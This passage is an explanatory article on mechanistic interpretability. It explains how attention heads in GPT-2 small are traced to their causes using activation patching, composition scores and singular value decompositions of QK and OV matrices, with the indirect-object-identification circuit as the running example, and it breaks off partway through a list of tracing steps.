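# Finding the causes of attention in language models by searching a few directions

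## How an attention head chooses where to look, and why the cause is hard to find

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The attention mechanism moves information between tokens, using small units called attention heads that copy from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones. For each token, every head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier token. Anyone with access to the model can record and plot these weights.

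The reason for a given pattern of weights is much harder to find. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, have worked extensively on tracing attention back to its causes. Several methods published since 2024 do this by examining only a few directions in the vectors that a head compares. How much work this saves and what it assumes depend on the arithmetic of a single head.

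### The residual stream

The vector for a token begins as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the word and, in some models, its position. Attention heads and feedforward layers (blocks that work on one token at a time) then compute new vectors, layer after layer, and add them to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Since every component only ever adds, the vector that reaches a given head is a plain sum:

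$$x_d = \sum_i o_{i,d}$$

Here $x_d$ is the residual stream at token $d$, and $o_{i,d}$ is the output of upstream component $i$ at that token. An upstream component is the embedding, or any head or feedforward layer that comes before the head in question. Researchers say that a component "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it, and "reads from" the stream when it multiplies it by a matrix.

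Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until a later component adds something that cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can directly use the output of a head in layer 3. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix to match, would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to stand for anything.

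The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents features, such as a name, a verb tense or a place in the sentence, as directions in the residual stream, and that a feature's strength is how far the vector extends along its direction. The architecture makes this plausible, because every component reads the stream through a linear projection, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to one. If there are anywhere near as many features as neurons, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

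### From two vectors to an attention weight

Most of the experiments on the causes of attention use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its token vectors have 768 dimensions. The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

A head has a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, each with 768 rows and 64 columns. The query matrix reduces the vector of the destination token (the token doing the attending) to 64 numbers. The key matrix does the same for a source token (a token that might receive the attention). The dot product of the two short lists is the attention score:

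$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The matrix $\Omega$ is the head's QK matrix. It is fixed after training, whereas $x_d$ and $x_s$ change with every prompt. Real models require some adjustments to the formula. GPT-2 has bias terms, which Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, absorb by appending a 1 to every token vector. Many newer models rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, show that under mild assumptions this rotation can be moved into the token vectors. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a head, can be folded into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor. The formula therefore holds quite widely, with one $\Omega$ per head.

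A function named softmax then turns the scores for one destination token into attention weights that sum to one. In GPT-2 small it takes this form, where 8 is the square root of 64:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{\exp(A'_{ds}/8)}{\sum_{j \le d} \exp(A'_{dj}/8)}$$

Suppose only two source tokens matter and one scores 8 points above the other. Their weights are about 73% and 27%. Adding 50 points to both scores doesn't change the weights. An upstream component can therefore contribute a lot to a score without affecting where the head attends, because it raised every competing score by the same amount.

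The attention weights settle which tokens a head takes from. A separate pair of matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, determines what it takes and where in the residual stream the result goes. Their product is the OV matrix, and the head's output at token $d$ is

$$o_d = \sum_s A_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its query, its keys, or the information its OV matrix moves from a source token. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. A search for the causes of one attention pattern has to examine queries and keys. Values become relevant when the search moves a step further back, to explain why an upstream head wrote what it did.

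### The singular value decomposition

The QK matrix of a GPT-2 small head has 768 × 768 entries, almost 590,000 numbers, but everything it computes passes through the 64 numbers of the query and the 64 numbers of the key. Its rank is therefore at most 64. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites such a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

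The vectors $u_k$ all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors $v_k$. The numbers $\sigma_k$, the singular values, are never negative and run from the largest to the smallest. With this sum in place of $\Omega$, the attention score becomes a sum of 64 ordinary numbers:

$$A'_{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each term multiplies how far the destination vector extends along $u_k$ by how far the source vector extends along $v_k$, and then by $\sigma_k$. If the first two values are 3 and 2 and the singular value is 4, the term adds 24 to the score. With 3 and −2 it subtracts 24, and with −3 and −2 it adds 24 again. No term pairs $u_k$ with the $v$ of a different term, so the 64 pairs are separate channels in this head's computation. The terms don't use the other 704 dimensions on each side, so what a component writes there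 can change the score only through layer normalisation.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads* that the OV matrix passes through the same 64-dimensional bottleneck. Its SVD also has the same shape, and each term pairs a direction the head reads at the source token with a direction it writes at the destination.

Every matrix has an SVD, even a matrix of random numbers, so finding 64 channels is not evidence that any of them corresponds to a feature.

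### Why inspection flags nearly everything

Suppose that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, at the last token of a sentence, puts most of its attention weight on the name "Mary". The head has 118 upstream components, made up of 108 attention heads, nine feedforward layers and the embedding. Each adds one vector to the residual stream at the last token and another at "Mary". Because the residual stream is the sum of these vectors, a researcher can split the attention score exactly into the components' contributions.

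The split rules out few upstream heads. Applying it to GPT-2 small, Franco and Crovella found that the great majority of upstream heads write at least something into the space that a given later head reads. Geometry alone makes this likely, since a randomly directed vector in 768 dimensions has, on average, a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace. Sorting the contributions by size helps only to a limited extent, because a large positive contribution may only offset a large negative one, and softmax cancels anything added equally to every source token's score.

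Looking at a smaller subspace might help. Perhaps the head responded to only two or three directions, and most of the 118 components wrote little in those. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, list finding the right subspace as the first obstacle, because there are infinitely many to try. Even a plane contains infinitely many directions, and the rotation argument rules out checking the coordinates one at a time. Their other obstacle is softmax, whose nonlinearity makes it hard to work out how much each contribution affected the head's attention.

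### Patching and what it costs

The established way to find causes inside a model is to change something and run the model again. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt and checks whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The researcher stores the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one stored activation in place of its own, such as the output of a single feedforward layer. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. According to *PatchLens* (2026), one such test requires two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model over a prompt). A study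 repeats the test across layers, token positions and many pairs of prompts.

The second prompt, the counterfactual, determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that respond to the landmark, while translating the Colosseum sentence into Italian would locate those that respond to the language. The experiment misses any component that responds the same way to the original prompt and the counterfactual, however much the behaviour depends on it. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis before they design the counterfactuals.

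The direction of the swap also matters. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether an activation is necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two components, A and B, that both feed a third. If the third requires both inputs, restoring only A has no effect, so denoising one component at a time misses them. Noising one at a time misses them when either input is enough, because the third still works with A corrupted. Both cases are plausible, since language models contain chains of dependent heads as well as redundant heads.

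Ordinary patching also changes everything downstream of the patched component, so it cannot tell whether one head acts on another directly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and store all activations.
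3. Run the original prompt again, give the sending head its counterfactual output, hold every other head at its original output, and record what the receiver (for instance the query of head 9.9) would become.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver changed, and measure the shift in the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The stored activations from steps 1 and 2 can be reused for every sender, but steps 3 and 4 must be repeated for each one. With 200 pairs, testing the 108 upstream heads against just the query of head 9.9 takes 43,600 forward passes.

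Automating the search removes the manual labour but still requires most of the computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes those whose removal barely changes the predictions. At the paper's level of detail, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and ACDC kept 68 of them for a task about comparing years. Earlier manual work had already found all 68. The results depended heavily, though, on the choice of corrupted prompts.

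A faster method uses gradients to estimate every component's effect from one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied it in *AtP* because exhaustive patching takes compute proportional to the number of components, which can be prohibitive in the largest models. They found it better than the other fast approximations they tried, though it missed some components that mattered. A few components can account for most of its error. In a GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total.

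Patching has become faster, so speed alone would be a weak reason to replace it. Its coarseness is a more persistent limit. Patching a head's output replaces all 768 numbers at once, which can show that the head matters but not which part of its output had the effect. A researcher can also patch along a single direction, but only after choosing the direction, which was the original problem.

### A circuit for completing a sentence

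To test a new method for finding causes, researchers need a case where the causes are already roughly known. Since 2022 that case has usually been indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. On more than 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

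They then worked backwards from the output, using path patching at each stage to find the heads that acted on those they had just found. This produced a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. It contained 26 attention heads, and the main groups are listed below.

| Heads | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | From "went" back to the first "John" | Information about "John", now available at "went" |
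| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | From the second "John" to the first | That the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | From the second "John" to "went" | Much the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
| Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal in the name movers' queries that steers them away from "John" |
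| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | From the final "to" to "Mary" | The name itself, to the output |

The inhibition heads are the most interesting group for studying attention because their output determines where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues showed that this output has two parts, one that identifies the name to avoid and one that identifies the position to avoid. They measured each part's effect on the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John", which was initially 3.55. When they patched in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the gap shrank to 2.45. When they kept the name and reversed the position, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Position clearly had the larger effect, and they traced the position information back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, where altering it did at least 88% as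 much damage as altering it in the inhibition heads.

The researchers in the 2022 work could not say what the position signal consisted of. Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, so they suspected that the signal encoded the distance between the two mentions of "John". They called this one of the most interesting open questions. Their work established that head 3.0 feeds head 7.9 and that head 7.9 feeds head 9.9, but it did not identify the directions these heads use.

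The circuit has known faults as an answer key. It performed well with everything outside it disabled, keeping 87% of the model's logit difference. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They barely examined the feedforward layers. The circuit is also an average over many sentences, and Franco and colleagues have since found that the connections GPT-2 uses depend strongly on the order of the names. A later method may therefore be right even if it disagrees with the 2022 circuit, and reproducing the circuit shows only that a method agrees with path patching, the technique used to find it.

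GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models in 2022. Researchers still use it, along with the IOI task, because they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly for that reason. It reports 79.7% accuracy for the model, well below 99.3%, perhaps because it used a stricter test than comparing the model's scores for two names.

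### Two assumptions behind a shorter search

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) assume that model components communicate through low-dimensional channels and that the singular vectors of QK matrices can expose those channels. Either assumption could be false even if the other is true. The first means that, in any given case, a head responds to only a few directions in what the upstream components wrote. If so, most of the contributions flagged by inspection are irrelevant to where the head attends.

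The other claim is that a researcher can find those few directions with little computation, using the model's existing weights and a single forward pass, without counterfactual prompts or training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder (which learns its own long list of directions). The search could fail even if the channels are as narrow as hoped. A head might respond to one direction that lies at an angle to all 64 singular directions, and the SVD would then spread that one cause over dozens of terms. The chain from head 3.0 through 7.9 to 9.9 was an obvious test case because its connections were known but its directions were not.

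## One- and two-dimensional channels between heads, read from GPT-2's weights

Merullo and colleagues studied this chain in *Talking Heads*, looking for its directions in GPT-2's weights before running the model on any sentence. They concluded that each inhibition head affects name mover 9.9 largely through a single direction, and that head 3.0 affects head 7.9 through two. They found no narrow channel when they applied the same analysis to a previous-token head and an induction head.

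### Scoring the link between two heads

The study covers one link for each kind of composition: query composition from the inhibition heads to head 9.9, value composition from duplicate-token head 3.0 to head 7.9, and key composition from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

For each link they computed the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1 W_2\|_F}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F}$$

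Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. The later head reads with $W_2$, which is its QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of its QK matrix for key composition, and its OV matrix for value composition. The formula treats token vectors as rows, so the matrix that acts first is on the left. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head doesn't read, the product and the score are both zero. The maximum score is 1, which requires two rank-one matrices with matching directions.

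The score had been useful on small toy models, but Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads with a known connection did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

### Why a narrow channel disappears in the full score

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives an identity that helps to explain the problem. (This is Richard Wang, not the Kevin Wang of the IOI study.) With $C$ for the composition score,

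$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The earlier head has 64 output directions, and $q_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th direction's share of the head's summed squared singular values. The later head has 64 input directions, with shares $p_k$ defined the same way, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between input direction $k$ and output direction $\ell$. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average over 4,096 pairs of directions, and a perfect match between one input direction and one output direction is a single entry in that average.

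Suppose that all the singular values are equal, one pair of directions matches exactly, and the rest are random. The match raises the score from 0.036, the level for two unrelated heads, to 0.039. That is almost eight standard deviations above chance, but it would not stand out in a trained model. For query composition in GPT-2 small, Wang found that 61% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance, and the median among those pairs was 18 standard deviations above. Another 27% scored at least two standard deviations below chance.

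In practice, a head's singular values are unequal. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that the score gives most weight to directions with large singular values. A channel that uses one of a head's weaker directions therefore adds even less to the total.

Merullo and colleagues' solution was to split the earlier head's OV matrix with the SVD and score each of its 64 rank-one terms separately. For a term $s\,u v^\top$, the singular value $s$ cancels:

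$$CS(s\,u v^\top,\, W_2) = \frac{\|v^\top W_2\|}{\|W_2\|_F}$$

The score now depends only on the direction the term writes in, regardless of its singular value. In the example above, the matching term would score 0.125 and each of the other 63 about 0.036.

A third number identifies the term, again counting from zero, so 8.6.2 is the term with the third-largest singular value in head 8.6. Its composition score with 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's terms. For comparison, the largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Each of the other inhibition heads also had a dominant term.

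| Composition | Link | Terms that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to 9.9 | One per head: 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 |
| Value | 3.0 to 7.9 | Two: 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| Key | 4.11 to 5.5 | None |

The two terms in head 3.0 scored highly with 7.9.6 in particular, which also connects 7.9 to 9.9. When Merullo and colleagues ran GPT-2 on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates, the directions of the two terms in head 3.0 separated the repeated tokens from the others quite well.

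A model does not necessarily use an outlier in its weights. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tested other language models and found that random heads were at least as concentrated in a few SVD directions as heads from the same layers selected for a role, which is a reason for caution about low-rank structure in general. The case for the channels in GPT-2 therefore depends on the results of intervening on them.

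### Removing one term from the weights

To test whether head 9.9 depends on a given term, Merullo and colleagues set that term's singular value to zero and rebuilt the OV matrix from the remaining 63 terms. The two new weight matrices are $U\sqrt{S'}$ and $\sqrt{S'}\,V^\top$, where $S'$ contains the edited singular values. The model then runs with these weights, so the change applies to every token of every sentence and, unlike activation patching, requires no counterfactual prompt.

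The inhibition score measures this effect. It is the attention weight that head 9.9 gives to "Mary" minus the weight it gives to the first "John". The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary", −1 if it all goes to the first "John", and 0 if the two get equal shares.

Removing the term with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but it had little effect in head 7.3. The drops are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 terms from one head and left the other inhibition heads intact.

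A harsher edit kept only one term in each inhibition head. Keeping the term with the highest composition score lowered the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the term with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. So one well-chosen term per head preserved almost half of the effect, and the size of a term's singular value was a poor guide to its importance. The rest of the effect disappeared with the deleted terms, so a one-dimensional channel is the main part of each link but probably not all of it.

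### Steering a head along one line

A rank-one term can only write multiples of one fixed vector, so Merullo and colleagues could replace a head's whole output with any multiple they chose, regardless of the prompt. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

Pushing the output of head 8.10 far enough one way along 8.10.1 made 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and pushing it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second name. The head's own attention could not have supplied the order of the names, because the intervention overwrote everything the head had copied from the sentence. The direction therefore encodes order rather than a particular name, which agrees with the larger effect of position that Wang and colleagues measured in 2022. The result also suggests a partial answer to the question they left open, which is that at least part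 of the position signal is a choice between the first and second names, encoded by the sign of the output along 8.10.1.

Head 3.0's two directions had a similar effect one step earlier. The researchers changed which name head 9.9 avoided by adding or subtracting vectors in the plane these directions span. They did this in the residual stream at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads. Random heads and terms from outside the channels did not have the same effect.

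One of those other terms, 8.3.0, is an especially useful control because its composition score with 9.9 is the highest of any term in GPT-2 small. Steering with it altered the inhibition score but did not switch the suppressed name by position, and deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. A high composition score can therefore point to a link that the model barely uses for the task.

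These tests measured only attention, and a change in attention might not change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues also described a "subspace illusion", in which patching along a direction can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the signals in the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked the model's final prediction.

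| Patched direction | Loss of logit difference | Switches to the other sentence's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition channel, taken from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| Single vector that Makelov and colleagues optimised for the task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Directions taken from the weights came fairly close to one that Makelov and colleagues had trained for the purpose. On average, the exchange almost eliminated the model's preference for the right name, but it switched the answer in only about a third of cases. A large effect alone cannot rule out the illusion, because the illusion is a misleadingly large effect. This objection applies less to the weight edit, which only deletes part of what a head already writes.

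### The laundry-list task

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were most active in lists, where they attended from a comma or an "and" back to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the heads had a more general function than choosing between two names, and designed a task to test this. Each prompt names objects to buy, then repeats all but one in shuffled order. If the list is a pencil, a cup and a banana, and the second sentence has mentioned the banana and the pencil, the model should continue with "cup". The shuffling stops the model from relying only on induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. The researchers generated 250 prompts for each list length from three to 20.

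GPT-2 small got worse as the lists grew, and it was strongly biased towards the last object. Scaling one inhibition term did not give enough control, because head 9.9 attended mostly to the first or last object at every value. The researchers therefore varied three terms together, leaving out head 7.3 because removing its term had mattered least. (They print the terms as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, the last apparently a slip for 8.10.1.) They ran the dataset at every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of ten, 9,261 in all, which took about 12 hours on one GPU for each list length.

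They then coloured each point by the object that 9.9 attended to most. The three-dimensional space was divided into wedges, with one region for the first object, another for the last, and thinner slices for those in between. Each extra object took up some of the same space, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and started to break up. Merullo and colleagues believe this crowding contributes to the failures on long lists, because the inhibition heads have to produce a more precise combination of values to select the right object.

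In the last step, the researchers set the three terms to values in a region that corresponded to the correct answer's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-object lists. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. Many of the gains exceeded 20 percentage points.

The researchers had to know where the answer was to choose the region, so GPT-2 did not become better at finding the missing object. The experiment does show that three directions are enough to influence which object the model copies. Even with this help, the model failed on about half of the eight-object lists, which is consistent with a limit in the channel. The evidence that crowding causes the original errors is weaker. The regions shrink as accuracy falls, but no experiment enlarged them to see whether accuracy recovered. Larger models also declined more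 slowly, with Pythia-6.9B doing well up to about ten objects, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the problem would persist with scale.

### A link with no dominant term

Merullo and colleagues reported no outlier in the decomposed score for key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, and they concentrated on the other two kinds of link.

A likely explanation is how much information the link has to carry. An inhibition head needs to indicate one of two positions, which a single number can do. Induction requires more information, as the breakdown in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows. The earlier head copies the previous token into the current token's part of the residual stream, and the later head attends where that copy matches its query. The copy has to distinguish "John" from tens of thousands of other tokens, which would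 be difficult with one or two directions.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found a much wider channel. They stacked the QK matrices of GPT-2's main induction heads, used the SVD to extract 50 shared directions, and edited a quarter of the model's attention heads. The model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence fell slightly when the edited heads could use only those 50 directions, and steeply when they could use everything else. They fixed the number of directions in advance, so a smaller subspace might also have worked, but 50 is not far below the 64 dimensions that a single head can read.

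An experiment by Wang seems to contradict this. Deleting two directions from GPT-2 small's residual stream, at every layer, reduced its ability to copy repeated random tokens by 92.3%, while deleting two random directions reduced it by 0.2%. Wang chose the two directions because they carried a lot of information about position and little about the tokens. The result shows that copying requires these directions, but they may not be sufficient for it. Perhaps the previous-token head needs them to find the previous token, whose identity then passes to the induction head along other directions. The deletion also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so it damaged much more than one connection between heads.

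The full-matrix score does better here than the decomposed one. In Wang's ranking, head 4.11 is the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head in GPT-2 small. The full-matrix score averages over all pairs of directions, so it can detect a link that involves dozens of moderately aligned pairs, which a search for a single outlier would miss. The two scores suit different kinds of link, so a researcher who doesn't know a channel's width in advance has reason to compute both.

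It is less clear how previous-token heads share the available directions. Song and colleagues could shuffle the OV matrices of the leading previous-token heads with only a mild loss, which suggests that these heads share a subspace. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found weak evidence in another model that different heads use separate subspaces for this behaviour. GPT-2 may also have more than one way to do induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a variant in which an earlier head copies the position of a token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts it forward by one through query composition. Representing a position could take fewer directions than representing a token's identity.

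The negative result is evidence against the general claim that heads communicate in one or two dimensions. But a head might still respond to only a few directions on any particular prompt. Within a single sentence, the link from head 4.11 to head 5.5 has to carry the identities of only a few tokens, so a few directions might account for why head 5.5 attends to a particular token, even if the link needs dozens to cover the whole vocabulary.

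### Looking beyond the known circuit

The main results all concern GPT-2 small, so Merullo and colleagues repeated part of the work on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Path patching revealed one inhibition head, 6.6, that affected name mover 9.5. As in GPT-2, a single term (6.6.2) carried most of the signal, and an induction head fed that term through value composition. Adding the final version of 6.6.2 to earlier published checkpoints from Pythia's training strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting the term weakened it.

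This is encouraging, but it covers only one inhibition head in one additional small model. Merullo and colleagues also could not cleanly calculate query and key composition scores for models that rotate queries and keys by position, as Pythia does, which limited how widely they could apply the method.

An appendix describes an attempt to recover the IOI circuit without running GPT-2. The search started from 7.9.6 and scored the earlier heads that might write to it and the later heads that might read from it. The full-matrix scores were noisy, but heads from the 2022 circuit stood out more clearly after decomposition. The paper describes the result once as almost the full circuit and once as a large chunk of it. The evidence for the improvement is a visual comparison, without a count of correct and false detections.

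Yamagiwa and colleagues have since tested the undecomposed composition score by ranking all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small and checking how well the ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles. The score achieved an average precision–recall area of 0.265. A random ranking would get about 0.25, because 36 is a quarter of the model's 144 heads. Their own measure, which ignores singular values and compares whole 64-dimensional subspaces, achieved 0.395. This suggests that some of the noise comes from weighting by singular values, and that removing the weighting helps even without isolating single directions. They did not test the decomposed score, so its advantage over the full version has not been measured in a comparable way.

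Merullo and colleagues also used the decomposed score to look for unknown connections. They found four terms, in heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, that scored highly with the QK matrix of 9.9 and that earlier circuit studies had not identified. They investigated head 8.3 further because its score was the highest. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it did not. The researchers therefore proposed that it directs 9.9 towards relevant words. However, when they steered with 8.3.0, 9.9's average attention to the relevant word rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied between examples. They had found a plausible link from the weights, but they needed prompts to work out its function, and their explanation remained tentative.

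In the main experiments, Merullo and colleagues chose the terms by hand. They used the 2022 circuit to decide which heads to compare, looked for outliers among those heads' terms, and tested the outliers on the task the circuit came from. They acknowledge this dependence on a well-studied model as a limitation. Without such a starting point, scoring every term of every earlier head against every later head would produce about 1.8 million numbers across the three types of composition. The highest scores may have little to do with the behaviour under study, as with 8.3.0. The scores are also the same for every prompt, whereas Franco and Crovella found that the relevant singular vectors depend on the input.

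## Splitting one attention score into singular directions

Franco and Crovella's 2024 method chooses directions based on the prompt. It splits a single attention score into 64 terms using the SVD of the head's QK matrix, and keeps the few terms that account for the score. It then finds the earlier heads that wrote in those directions and repeats the procedure on each of them. Merullo and colleagues had picked one or two terms per head by hand, but this method uses a fixed rule to pick them separately for every head and every pair of tokens.

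### The sparse decomposition hypothesis

Each of the 64 terms in an attention score is the product of three numbers: the destination token's coordinate along $u_k$, the singular value $\sigma_k$, and the source token's coordinate along $v_k$. With GPT-2's bias terms included, Franco and Crovella write the QK matrix as

$$\Omega = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q \\ b_Q^\top \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} W_K \\ b_K^\top \end{bmatrix}^\top$$

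The 1 appended to each token vector gives this matrix 769 rows and columns, but its rank is still at most 64, so the number of terms stays the same.

The sparse decomposition hypothesis concerns heads that detect something low-dimensional in each of the two tokens. When both tokens contain what the head detects, the terms in a distinct subset of the 64 should be large. If that subset has only a few terms, their sum approximates the whole score.

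The paper offers a partial reason to expect this. Suppose a head has to give a high score to one pair of vectors, $x$ and $y$. The rank-one matrix of a given size that scores the pair highest is the outer product of $x$ and $y$, scaled to that size. Training might therefore build a term with $u_k$ along $x$ and $v_k$ along $y$. If a head responds to many pairs, each pair could have its own term only if the $x$ vectors were orthogonal to each other and the $y$ vectors were too. Franco and Crovella expect each feature in real models to be spread over a few singular directions instead. The argument shows what training could usefully do. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), Franco, Loughridge and Crovella later looked for the emergence of sparsity in real models.

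### The rule for signal and noise

A few of the 64 terms are usually large and positive, and many others lie on both sides of zero. Franco and Crovella define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and the signal as the remaining terms. To separate them, a researcher sorts the terms from most negative to most positive and adds them in that order. The noise consists of all the terms before the one that makes the running total positive.

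A made-up head with only three terms is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Term | Singular value | Destination coordinate | Source coordinate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The score is 12. Terms 1 and 3 cancel, so they are the noise, and term 2 is the whole signal, even though term 1's singular value is two and a half times that of term 2.

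The example also shows that a score can be sparse even when the matrix does not have low rank. A matrix has approximately low rank when most of its singular values are close to zero, and a researcher could then drop the small terms for every prompt. The matrix in the table has no negligible singular values, and its score is sparse only because both tokens have large coordinates along the second pair of directions. For a destination token with coordinates (3, 0.1, 0.2) and a source token with coordinates (2, −0.5, 0.5) in the same head, the terms become 30, −0.1 and 0.1, and the signal moves to term 1. A researcher therefore has to work out which terms matter separately for each pair of tokens.

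Franco and Crovella illustrate the effect with inhibition head 8.6. On one prompt, the head gave a token pair a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83. About six of the 64 terms made up nearly all of that score.

The rule splits the token vectors as well as the score. Let $\hat{x}_d$ be the part of the destination vector that lies in the space spanned by the chosen $u_k$, and let $z_d$ be the rest. Define $\hat{x}_s$ and $z_s$ in the same way with the chosen $v_k$. Since each $u_k$ pairs only with its own $v_k$, the mixed products are zero:

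$$A'_{ds} = \hat{x}_d^\top \Omega\, \hat{x}_s + z_d^\top \Omega\, z_s$$

The second product is the sum of the noise terms and is close to zero. Franco and Crovella compare this step to denoising in signal processing, where an engineer writes a recording as a sum of waves and drops the weak ones.

The rule's obvious weakness is that it ignores a term's size. If the source coordinate in the first row of the table were 0.2 instead of −0.2, the first term would be 0.1. With no negative term to offset, all three terms would count as signal, although the score would have risen only from 12 to 12.2. The rule can also discard too much. With terms of 12, 4 and −5, it treats the last two as noise, so the analysis omits a term a third as large as the largest one. Franco and Crovella call the rule a simple heuristic and consider it perhaps too permissive.

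### Working backwards from the name movers

With the signal directions in hand, the next task is to find out which heads wrote in them. Franco and Crovella call the full procedure singular vector tracing. On an IOI prompt it runs as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on the prompt once, storing what every head wrote at every token.
2. Start with one of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 or 10.0) and a pair of tokens.
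3. Continue only if the head puts more than 50% of its attention on that one source token, and only if the source is not the first token of the prompt.
4. Split the score into its terms and apply the noise rule to obtain the signal directions.
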